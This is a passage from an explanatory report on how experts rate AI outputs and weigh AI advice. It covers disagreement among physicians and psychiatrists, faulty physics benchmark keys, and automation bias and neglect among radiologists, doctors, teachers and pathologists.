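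Experts can also disagree because they interpret a vague question differently. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians who checked AI answers to health questions against set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two raters, so if each case had a right answer, at least about 11% of the judgements were wrong.

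Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% could reflect physicians' views of particular cases or inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

Raters seem to disagree more when a question lacks information than when the medicine is unsettled. Physicians had already labelled some of the health questions by type of uncertainty in a separate group process. Raters disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, and 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context. Perhaps each physician filled the gaps by imagining a different patient. But the labels accounted for only about 3% of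 the variation in disagreement.

Clearer instructions can also increase agreement. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts classified the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news. After the researchers refined the guidelines, Krippendorff's alpha for the type of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Clearer guidelines may remove misunderstandings, but they can also impose a standard. *NewsBench*'s guidelines classify Al Jazeera, but not the BBC, as state-controlled media. Experts who follow this rule will agree with each other whether or not the distinction is correct.

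### When the answer key is wrong

Well-posed physics problems have right answers, so when an AI disagrees with the answer key, one of them is wrong, and sometimes the key is. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in all of these cases.

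Here the disagreement disappeared once the specialists checked their work, as we would expect if someone had made an error. But comparing the AI's answers with the specialists' can't reveal mistakes they both make.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many more faults of this kind. Physicists reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. In 143 cases, the question or the reference answer was faulty. In another 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Only the remaining 12 were real errors by the model.

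Some of the faulty questions had more than one right answer. A question from another benchmark asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use. The conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, so physicists could disagree and both be right. Adding a line that states the convention removes the problem.

Such faults can greatly distort a model's score. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, experts repaired 29 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Reviewers of the other 250 questions checked only answers that the graders had marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that the graders had marked right.

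### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Psychiatrists who judge a chatbot's advice rarely have a correct answer to compare it with. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

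In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked above all whether an answer could hurt someone. Another put engagement first, because a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and not try again. The third stressed culture and context, because an answer that suits one community could be wrong for another.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Safety-first psychiatrist's mean | Engagement-first psychiatrist's mean | Context-first psychiatrist's mean |
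|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

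Agreement was poor on all eight factors. On boundaries and disclaimers, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, clearly worse than chance.

The psychiatrists also disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their scores for answers about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the mean of all three psychiatrists, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed as much about answers on hallucinations as about those on suicide, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

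The raters differed systematically. Across all factors, the safety-first psychiatrist scored answers higher than the context-first psychiatrist in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On boundaries, the context-first psychiatrist rated 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the safety-first psychiatrist rated a 4.

Both psychiatrists could explain their ratings. The context-first psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist thought the reminder essential because a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom they could turn to. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

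Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different standards and that more discussion would not have resolved this. They warn that longer training might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. But they didn't test whether the disagreement would shrink if the psychiatrists discussed their disputed ratings and scored the answers again.

Some of the disagreement may also be about facts, such as whether cold answers drive people away, which researchers could test by following users over time. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. When psychiatrists disagree about which answers endanger suicidal users, some of them may be wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

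### Limits of the psychiatry study

The boundaries scale may have caused part of the disagreement. On that scale, a 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 is for an answer that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor and avoids diagnosis, but includes no statement that it comes from an AI, fits neither description. The context-first psychiatrist may have been following the written scale by giving a 2 whenever there was no disclaimer. Scoring disclaimers and referrals separately might have removed much of the disagreement.

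The negative alpha comes mainly from that psychiatrist's much lower scores, not from opposite rankings. The intraclass correlation for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings of the answers agreed very weakly.

On the printed harm scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so the context-first psychiatrist's high scores should mean that this psychiatrist saw the least potential harm. Jafari and colleagues take them to mean the most, which would fit a generally strict outlook. If the psychiatrist read the scale backwards, part of the disagreement was a mistake.

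The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so we can't tell whether their differences reflect schools of thought or personal habits. All three had trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so we don't know how consistent each one was, and they explained their standards only after rating. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which shows that such disagreement occurs but not how common it is, and they call for studies with more experts.

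The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one reply at a time. The engagement-first psychiatrist reported having to imagine who would receive the answer, and said that another rater might imagine someone else. A longer conversation would fill in some details about that person, but it could also give experts more to disagree about.

Clinicians agreed much more closely in a study that used longer conversations. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time.

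The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, which classed a chatbot's failure to mention that it was an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. They therefore did not have to decide how much a missing disclaimer mattered, the question that divided the psychiatrists most. They also received feedback between batches, and all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Because the two studies differed in so many ways, we can't tell how much the longer conversations helped. Clinicians can evidently agree about suicide risk when someone fixes the standard in advance, but the psychiatrists might not have accepted that standard.

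### When experts differ by more than the effect

Sometimes researchers find large disagreements and can't tell what caused them. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of research instructions and tools improves AI's work. The AI systems had to plan a search for genes that predict whether immunotherapy will help a patient with lung cancer. Two experts scored 21 plans from 1 to 7 without knowing which systems had used the package. The 12 plans made with the package averaged 5.50, and the 9 made without it averaged 5.11.

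The experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average, which is more than the 0.39-point improvement. Random disagreement partly cancels over many plans, so an improvement smaller than the disagreement can still be detected. The main problem is that 21 plans are too few. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have made no difference. If the true effect is about as large as the measured one, roughly 30 plans of each type would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

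If one expert had scored every plan 0.67 points higher than the other, the comparison would have been unaffected, because both experts scored all the plans. But their intraclass correlation was −0.15, which here means that when one expert scored a plan above their own average, the other tended to score it slightly below theirs. With so few plans, this could be chance.

Yao and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the disagreement, including a poor rating scale, too little training, real ambiguity about what makes a good plan, and plans too similar to tell apart. They did not check whether the proposed genes predict anything, although that part of the task has a right answer. They work for the company that publishes the package, but they call their result exploratory and acknowledge that it doesn't establish a benefit.

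### Keeping disagreement or choosing one answer

Averaging ratings can produce a standard that no expert holds. Suppose one psychiatrist gives an answer a 2 because it has no disclaimer and another gives it a 4 because it refers the user to a professional. The average is 3, which on the study's scale describes an answer with a partial disclaimer, although neither psychiatrist thought the answer had one.

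Jafari and colleagues therefore see averaging as a policy choice. Strict disclaimers might drive away people who have no other support, while looser ones might lead users to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. They recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start and labelling each rating with it. For the most disputed cases, they suggest human review or more cautious AI responses. They also note that patients and carers may have standards of their own.

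A single official answer also doesn't show how contested a case was. If two of three doctors reject an answer and an AI grader accepts it, the grader is marked wrong, just as it would be if all three had rejected it. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that keeping all the verdicts would let researchers tell a clear mistake from agreement with a minority. This requires more raters than most studies have. In their own data, 94% of cases had only two raters, so when raters disagreed there was usually no majority.

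The main objection is that someone still has to decide. A chatbot either reminds a user that it is an AI or doesn't, and a doctor checking an AI's prescription renewal must approve or refuse it. *NewsBench* has a senior expert choose the final label when other experts disagree. Raters who check facts must call a claim true unless clear evidence contradicts it, even if experts legitimately disagree. This rule gives every claim a verdict, but it gives a disputed claim the same label as one that everyone has confirmed.

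Developers can keep the individual ratings after making a decision, so they can apply a different rule later without asking the experts to rate again. But they should first check whether a disagreement is about facts, because they should not treat an error, such as a wrong dose for a patient with kidney disease, as a difference of opinion.

When experts disagree about standards, the right standard may depend on the setting. A crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. A general chatbot has no fixed setting, since its next user might be suicidal or just curious about coping strategies. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could look for signs of suicide risk during the conversation and change its standard accordingly, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

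## How much weight experts give to a machine's answer

Experts often see a machine's answer before they give their own. A radiologist may get an AI's estimate along with the X-ray, and the doctors in Utah saw the AI's recommendation before they decided whether to authorise a renewal. The expert then has to decide how much the machine's answer should influence her own. She may give it too little weight and miss good advice, or too much and accept its errors.

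Experimenters have found both mistakes. To compare their results, we need to know what the right weight would be.

### The right weight

The arithmetic is simplest with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean it has a probability of 75%. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

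Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. On the X-ray she sees a faint shadow, which is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. An AI then flags the patient, which it does nine times as often for patients with pneumonia as for those without it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply the odds by both ratios to get 1 × 2 × 9, or 18 to 1. They are independent if, among patients with pneumonia, the AI flags those with and without a shadow equally often, and the same is true among patients without pneumonia.

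People don't always give evidence its full weight. Two exponents can describe this:

**final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI's likelihood ratio)^b**

Before the doctor sees the AI's answer, her odds are 2 to 1. If d and b are both 1, she gives her own odds and the AI's answer full weight and ends at 18 to 1. If b is 0.5 and d is still 1, she gives the AI's answer half weight, so its ratio of 9 shrinks to its square root, 3, and she ends at 6 to 1.

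| How the doctor uses the AI's answer | Final odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (b = 0) | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Half weight (b = 0.5) | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Full weight (b = 1) | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Double weight (b = 2) | 162 to 1 | 99% |

*Automation neglect* means giving a machine's answer less weight than its accuracy justifies (the first two rows), and *automation bias* means giving it more (the last row). Agarwal and colleagues define both terms by comparing b with d, so a doctor who gives half weight to everything, including her own observations, counts as generally cautious rather than biased against machines.

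The wrong weight doesn't always lead to the wrong decision. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics whenever pneumonia is more likely than not would treat this patient in all four rows. A doctor who wants to be 90% sure would treat the patient only if she gave the AI at least a little over two-thirds of its proper weight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the AI flagged the patient because of the same shadow. Its likelihood ratio of 9 already includes most of the evidence from the shadow, so the doctor's own observation adds little, and the correct odds are closer to 9 to 1 than to 18 to 1. If she multiplies anyway, she will put the chance that the patient is healthy at 1 in 19 when it is about 1 in 10.

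Counting the same evidence twice is a separate mistake from giving the AI the wrong weight. The doctor may trust the AI exactly as much as its record justifies and still count the shadow twice. She can't fix this by always trusting the AI a bit less, because the overlap differs from patient to patient. She and the AI may both be relying on the same shadow for one patient, while for the next she may have heard a cough that the AI has no record of. The two mistakes can also cancel out, as when a doctor ignores the overlap but happens to give the AI just over two-thirds of its proper weight and so arrives at 9 to 1.

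Ignoring overlap can even move an expert's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and an AI reports a 40% chance for one of them, which taken alone is a reason to worry. But the radiologist has already seen a large shadow on the X-ray. For shadows like this one, the AI usually reports about 70% if the patient has the disease and about 40% if the cause is harmless. The report should therefore make her less worried. If she treats it as separate evidence, she will compare it with the usual 20% and worry more. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake *signal dependence neglect*.

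Raters who check AI-written answers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a doctor accepts a chatbot's diagnosis because its explanation sounds right, she still has only one opinion, because the same system produced both the diagnosis and the explanation.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

The 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at its predictions for 50 sample patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

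The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a radiologist or the AI gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AI scored 0.85. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have scored 0.88, so radiologists could have benefited from using the AI well.

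On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not detectably improve the radiologists' accuracy. It moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the reference standard, which was the pooled view of five chest specialists. Clinical histories reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which shows that the histories contained useful information the AI lacked.

The average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who combined evidence correctly would not get worse, because she could always ignore an unhelpful prediction.

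To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two exponents using data from radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI. Most of these radiologists had waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again or had given their own assessment first, which limited the influence of the AI's earlier answers. In the best-fitting model, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly its full weight and the AI about a quarter of its full weight. In the pneumonia example, a doctor with these weights would end at odds of about 3.3 to 1, or 77%, when the right answer is 90% or more.

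In the same model, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made them worse, because a person who merely underreacts still moves in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap can. The researchers sorted the judgements by what this mistake should do to them:

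| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of judgements | Change in average error with AI (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the right direction and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves in the right direction but may go too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the judgements almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest.

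These habits affect how a hospital should divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case of airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, but should see the AI's prediction in only a few of them. It would be worth showing them the prediction in many more cases if they combined the evidence correctly.

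That advice applies to one algorithm published in 2019 and to people who had just encountered it. The "right" weight also depends on treating the five specialists' pooled view as correct.

People can also underreact to a machine because they overrate their own judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied members of the public who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help judge whether statements were true. These fact-checkers, too, would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident. They gave its predictions about the right weight but gave too much to their own impressions. Telling such people how accurate the AI is would probably help little, because they already judge it fairly.

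Underreacting to the AI's answer matters most while human judgment can still improve accuracy. The same researchers estimated that if the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best division of work would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

### An equally accurate test with a different name

In the radiology experiment, the researchers had to estimate how much weight the AI deserved. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a test and stating its accuracy. They recruited 372 Danish primary care doctors from 21.5% of the country's clinics and showed each of them six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of an infection, saw a test result and estimated the chance again.

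Half of the doctors saw results from a dipstick, a urine test strip they all knew well. The other half saw results from an AI tool that used the patient's records. The researchers told both groups that the test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result appears in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected patients, so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result appears in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected patients, so it cuts the odds to a third.

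Doctors who saw the dipstick result changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those who saw the AI's result changed theirs by 10.9 points, or 41% less.

Most of this difference came from doctors who largely ignored the AI. Huang and colleagues counted doctors as non-adopters if their estimates moved by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. By this measure, 34.1% of doctors ignored the AI and 6.7% ignored the dipstick. The remaining doctors responded as strongly to a positive AI result as to a positive dipstick. A hospital that saw only the 41% figure might try to persuade all its doctors to trust the AI somewhat more, even though many already give its positive results about the right weight.

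Even doctors who used the AI gave too little weight to its negative results. Across the whole AI group, doctors multiplied the odds by about 1.8 after a positive result and divided them by about 1.8 after a negative one, when they should have multiplied by 2 and divided by 3. They did not underweight negative dipstick results. Medical students learn that a negative result from a sensitive test helps to rule out a disease, and Huang and colleagues think that doctors apply this rule to tests they know but don't work it out again for a new tool. Giving negative AI results too little weight also affected treatment. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

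Some caution about the AI may have been reasonable, because it drew on the patient's medical history, part of which the doctors had already read in the case description. The dipstick gave them new information. A doctor who allowed for this overlap should revise their judgment less after seeing the AI's result. But the second part of the experiment suggests that few doctors reasoned this way. Huang and colleagues showed them three more patients, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. They told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and others that it had not.

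Some of the doctors learned that the AI's result doubles the odds of infection and that a positive dipstick multiplies them by 1.4. If the two results are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2.8. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick, they only double the odds. Doctors who combined the results correctly would have changed their estimates by 7.3 percentage points less on average when the AI had used the dipstick. The doctors whose AI had used it changed their estimates by almost the same amount as those whose AI had not, even though every screen showed a reminder of the overlap. Among similar patients, adding a positive dipstick that the AI had already used nearly doubled the number of antibiotic prescriptions, though from a low starting point.

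Doctors' age, sex, prescribing quality and familiarity with chatbots did not predict whether they would ignore the AI, though clinics that used more email and video consultations had fewer doctors who ignored it. When Huang and colleagues asked what had influenced their decisions, the doctors who ignored the AI more often said that they distrusted it or complained that they couldn't see how it worked. These were one-time encounters with an imaginary tool, so doctors could not check whether it was as accurate as the researchers said.

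### Teachers who left harsh grades alone

Other experimenters have found that experts accept machines' answers too readily. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the right grade. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where the student had four answers right and deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student had one right and deserved a 2.

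| | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: fair grade 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: fair grade 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade teachers were shown was too harsh, their final grades were further from the fair grade if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, while the unadjusted averages differ by 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters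 than comparing the significance of the two separate results.

The teachers also gave too much weight to a colleague's grade. The checklist showed what the student deserved, so the suggested grade of 5 should have had no influence, whoever gave it. Yet teachers shown a supposed colleague's grade ended 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair grade. The AI label added a further, smaller error.

It is unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. Based on a statistical analysis of the answers, they suggest that teachers defer to a harsh AI because it seems competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions, so a high opinion of its ability can't be why they deferred to it more. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying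 their choice. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that what surprised her most was the gap between what teachers said about AI and what they did.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents them as the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The evidence for differences between groups is weaker than this suggests, because some of the confidence intervals overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the comparisons.

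### Pathologists and an AI that was often wrong

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when pathology experts see estimates from an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, which is hard to do by eye and often leads to disagreement. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with the AI's estimate beside each one. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many others.

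The experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI than without it. But in about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer about whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the total, the minimum for a common genetic test.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI's estimates pulled the experts towards them. Researchers who study advice often use this formula:

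**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the AI's answer and 1 if she adopts it. If she first says 20%, the AI says 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Using a related regression, the researchers found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. They interpret this as *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been given.

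Equal weights can be correct. If an expert and an AI are about equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best estimate is the average of the two. Earlier work cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice from other people, which researchers normally regard as too little. The study's design may also exaggerate the AI's influence. An expert who judges an image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers even without an AI, and this makes her first estimate look less important than it was. Some of the 7% might have changed their minds anyway, and a comparison group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how many.

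The results under time pressure are stronger evidence that the experts relied on the AI too much. The researchers limited the experts' time on half of the images, and on those the AI's estimate had more influence, although it was no more accurate. Hurried experts did not change from a right estimate to a wrong one more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their own first estimates.

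### How both findings could be true

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers count as automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues' measure counts changes from a right answer to a wrong one, but an expert can make such a change while giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a doctor's own evidence favors pneumonia by 2 to 1 and the AI's evidence is 9 to 1 against it. The combined odds of pneumonia are 2 to 9 if she gives the AI full weight and 2 to 3 if she gives it half, so either way she concludes that the patient probably doesn't have pneumonia. If the patient does have it, she has gone from right to wrong, and the measure would count her as a case of automation bias even though she gave the AI only half the weight she should have.

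Usually accurate advice is sometimes wrong, so anyone who uses it sensibly will sometimes make an error by following it. To show that experts give a machine's answers too much weight, researchers need to compare the errors those answers cause with the errors they prevent, or give the experts enough information to see that an answer is wrong. Goulas and colleagues provided that information with their checklist.

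The experiments also differ in what they compare AI with. Danish doctors gave it less weight than a dipstick test, while Greek teachers gave a harsh AI grade more weight than a colleague's. Both results would make sense if experts trusted a new machine more than another person but less than an instrument they had used for years. This ordering is a guess, because none of these studies compared all three. The doctors may also have given AI less weight because, unlike a dipstick, it threatened their professional self-image.

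How hard it is to disagree might matter too. A teacher can accept a grade of 5 without doing anything, but correcting it means adding up the checklist and overruling someone. The fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident. Radiologists, however, took 4% longer per patient with AI help, so laziness is unlikely to explain their mistakes. Whether experts make their own estimate first may also matter. The Danish doctors had to write theirs down before they saw a test result, which might make people stick to it, while the teachers saw the grade of 5 first. But the doctors with the dipstick followed the same order as those with the AI, so the order can't explain why the AI had less influence than the dipstick.

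The direction of the error is harder to interpret. Experts might accept a machine's answer more readily when it seems cautious, such as a strict grade or a warning of disease. The Danish doctors' weak response to negative AI results fits this idea. Huang and colleagues doubt it, because doctors who feared missing an infection should react less to a negative result than to a positive one, and these doctors reacted equally to both. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this idea, in which radiologists fear being sued and so report the higher of their own estimate and the AI's. The results contradicted it, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Only the teachers' study deliberately varied the direction of a wrong answer, and it used a single suggested grade, so nobody knows yet whether teachers would treat a 3 or a 7 in the same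 way.

Accountability is another possible explanation. A teacher who leaves an AI's grade unchanged may feel that the school's system shares the blame for any mistake, while a doctor who follows an unfamiliar AI may feel exposed if it is wrong. None of the Danish doctors mentioned liability, but Danish doctors are rarely sued, so American doctors might answer differently. Agarwal and colleagues paid some radiologists extra for accuracy, which made no significant difference. But a bonus is a weak substitute for the threat of a lawsuit, and none of these experiments varied who would take the blame for an error.

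Experience with a tool could correct either mistake, if experts find out when the tool was wrong. Huang and colleagues cite Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study of blood clots, in which radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time, though they never stopped rejecting some. But feedback doesn't always help. DHInsights reports on experiments in which an AI wrongly classified invented patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Doctors didn't notice the AI was wrong, even though they saw whether each patient recovered. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors missed that too. They did no better than people without medical training in an earlier study.

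## How an AI label changes the rating of the same work

A doctor who receives advice from an AI must decide how far to follow it and may also have to rate it. An AI label can lower her rating, as it did when the cardiologist scored the discharge letter. To measure the label's effect, researchers have to separate it from everything else that affects the score.

### The label-swap experiment

In a *label-swap experiment*, researchers randomly assign raters to be told that the same piece of work was produced by a human or by an AI. The work's true quality is the same under both labels, and with enough raters, both groups contain similar shares of strict and lenient people. Quality, severity and error therefore cancel out on average, and the difference between the two average ratings is the label effect. Comparing ratings of AI letters with ratings of doctors' letters can't isolate this effect,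 because the letters differ as well as the labels. The Greek teachers who saw the same wrong grade under a colleague's name or an AI's took part in a label-swap experiment.

Researchers can also swap the labels on both human and AI work. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

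| Average trust | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A professional wrote the answer | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o wrote the answer | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Readers trusted an answer 0.11 to 0.14 points more when it was labelled as human, whether a professional or GPT-4o had written it. Under the same label, they trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.22 to 0.25 points more than the professionals'. With every answer labelled truthfully, GPT-4o scored 3.78 and the professionals 3.67, so its lead was 0.11, half or less of its lead under equal labels.

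If a text scores 7 when labeled as human work and 6 when labeled as AI work, the AI label may have lowered the score or the human label may have raised it. To find out, researchers need a third group of raters who see no label.

A label's effect can also depend on what else raters expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles. Readers trusted a profile less when it was labeled "AI", but only if they believed the set mixed AI and human profiles. A company that asks experts to compare AI work with human work creates such a mixture.

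### Why guesses about authorship are not enough

Some researchers hide the source, ask raters who they think wrote each text, and compare the ratings of texts attributed to humans with those of texts attributed to AI. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, did this with 43 licensed mental health clinicians in Sweden, nearly all of them psychologists. The clinicians read questions sent to a newspaper's advice column and judged two answers to each, the expert's published answer and one from a chatbot built on GPT-4.

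The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, not significantly different from chance. But they gave higher ratings to answers they thought an expert had written. On a scale from 1 to 5, those answers averaged 3.75 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for answers they attributed to an AI. For emotional empathy, the averages were 4.12 and 2.42. The researchers see this as a bias towards experts.

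Answers that raters attribute to humans could also have higher scores without any bias in the ratings. A clinician might score every answer on its merits but believe that AI writes poor advice, and so guess afterwards that a human wrote every answer she gave a 4 or 5. The answers she attributes to humans will average at least 4 and the rest at most 3, although her guesses had no influence on her scores. If the chatbot's answers were slightly better, she would also guess wrong more than half the time. The finding that 45% of guesses were correct is consistent with this, but also with random guessing.

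Asking raters to guess who wrote a text only after they have rated it prevents the guess from changing the rating, but a suspicion that began while reading could still influence both. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) used this order when it had 830 members of the public rate replies to couples with relationship problems and then guess whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written them.

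Hiding the source is still the right way to compare the quality of the work. The clinicians rated the chatbot's answers higher than the experts' for emotional and motivational empathy, and their ratings for scientific quality did not differ significantly. Those results don't depend on anyone's guesses about the source, but they cover only six questions and an old AI model.

### The same medical advice under two labels

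Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an early label-swap experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine doctors. They showed every participant eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was right in six cases and deliberately wrong in two.

Some doctors read that the advice came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist, and others read that it came from CHEST-AI, a well-trained AI model. Both were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each doctor was told about only one source, so none was prompted to compare the two.

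The doctors rated the advice from 1 to 7 on four questions, which the researchers averaged.

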